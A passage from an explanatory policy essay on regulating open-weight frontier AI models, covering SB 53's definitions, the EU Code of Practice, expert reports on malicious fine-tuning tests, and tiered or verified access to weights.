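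Two definitions in the law affect claims that a model adds little to existing risk, or that its weights are secure. "Catastrophic risk" means a contribution to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. The definition excludes information already available in a similar form from a source "other than a foundation model". A developer can therefore cite a textbook as an existing source, but not someone else's open-weight model. This is stricter than the NTIA's 2024 approach, which also counted existing models in the baseline.

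The other definition concerns theft. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, but stolen weights count as one only if the theft leads to death or injury. If someone stole a model whose safety depended entirely on filters, this rule would not require the developer to report it until somebody was hurt or killed, when the warning would be much less useful. This is probably the law's most serious gap for anyone relying on a safety claim about a hosted model.

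SB 53 doesn't cover people who strip safety training from an existing model, because it applies to those who have themselves used, or plan to use, the required amount of computing to train a model. As in the EU, only the original developer has safety duties.

New York has its own law on frontier models, the RAISE Act. At the federal level, NIST's draft guidance on misuse risk (AI 800-1) is voluntary, and Congress's bills were still pending in December 2026.

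### What the expert reports advise

The two main international reports have no legal force and are not meant to make policy. They are still useful to regulators because experts from rival countries and companies contributed to both.

Bengio and colleagues advise developers not to release open-weight models without first evaluating the risks. They think the usual tests for closed models are necessary but not enough for open ones. They also say that, before full publication, a developer can give auditors complete access and release the model to progressively larger groups.

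The 2026 Singapore Consensus is more specific about the extra test. It calls for testing models with malicious fine-tuning and notes that few developers do this. Its contributors included people from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei, so this view is not limited to one country's safety researchers. The Consensus also describes filtering the training data as currently the hardest safeguard to remove after release.

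Both reports recommend preparing for the times when prevention fails. The measures include screening orders for synthetic DNA to guard against biological attacks, and faster patching and backups that attackers can't reach to guard against cyberattacks. These measures work against people who use stripped models and people who use no model at all, and they don't depend on any developer's promise.

The EU's Code is the official document closest to this advice. SB 53 is further from it, since a developer can comply without ever removing a model's refusals. The UK's AI Security Institute advises developers to name the attackers they have in mind when they test safeguards. For an open-weight model, a developer that does this honestly has to include someone who can edit the weights.

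### Would such duties ban open release?

No law or code discussed here forbids publishing weights, but a signatory of the EU Code may release a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must restrict the model or withhold it. Opponents can argue that these duties amount to a ban. No known safeguard reliably survives determined tampering, so developers can't yet satisfy a rule that counts only robust safeguards. As models improve, fewer of them will be harmless without safeguards, and eventually developers couldn't release any leading model with open weights.

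The first step of this argument is right for some models. If a model stripped of its safety training would give novices serious help with a weapon, and they couldn't get that help elsewhere, the developer has no obvious way to publish the original model under the Code. Supporters of the rule should admit this, since preventing such releases is much of its purpose.

The argument is too strong for most models. A developer can still publish a model that remains harmless after testers strip its safety training and retrain it. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss in 2025, after its worst-case tests found that the model stayed below the company's threshold. Developers can also point to what other models on the market already do, which the Code mentions as a consideration in risk analysis. Bengio and colleagues add that the benefits of openness may outweigh the extra risk when a model isn't capable enough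 to be dangerous.

The rules also apply to few companies. In a statement among artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, the people who led the drafting of the safety chapter say they assumed only about 5 to 15 developers would fall under it. They worry that if the computing threshold stays where it is while training gets cheaper, universities and smaller companies could end up with duties designed for the largest developers. The Code lets smaller companies write shorter reports and ask the AI Office for help, but a worst-case test like OpenAI's could cost $1 million in computing alone. The Commission can raise the threshold, and should do so before the rules start to cover models that pose little danger.

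A harder objection is that the EU can't keep weights out of Europe. If a developer elsewhere publishes a dangerous model, criminals in Europe can still download it, while European companies that obey the law may have to do without it. The EU would then lose the benefits and still face much of the risk. This is a strong reason to seek international agreement on the most dangerous releases, but a weaker reason to have no rule, because a large developer that wants European customers risks losing them if it breaks the rule.

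Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to order a recall, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. A recall works well for a hosted model but can't remove the copies of an open one that people have saved, so a regulator that wants to influence an open release has to act before it happens. The Act helps because developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the computing threshold, which may be before training has finished.

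Some proposals fall between full release and none. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) recommends tiers of openness based on demonstrated safety and the risk in context, so that developers could share more capable models under the right conditions. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* similarly argues for stricter conditions on more advanced models, and suggests that developers might in future release some weights only to verified users.

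Verified access would let a hospital or a university study and adapt a model that the public couldn't download, but a leak from any one organisation could make the weights public. If each of 200 verified organisations had an independent 1% chance of leaking the weights in a year, the chance of at least one leak would be 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. Verified access therefore needs either very few organisations or strong security at each of them. Otherwise, the developer should assess the model as if it were going to publish the weights.
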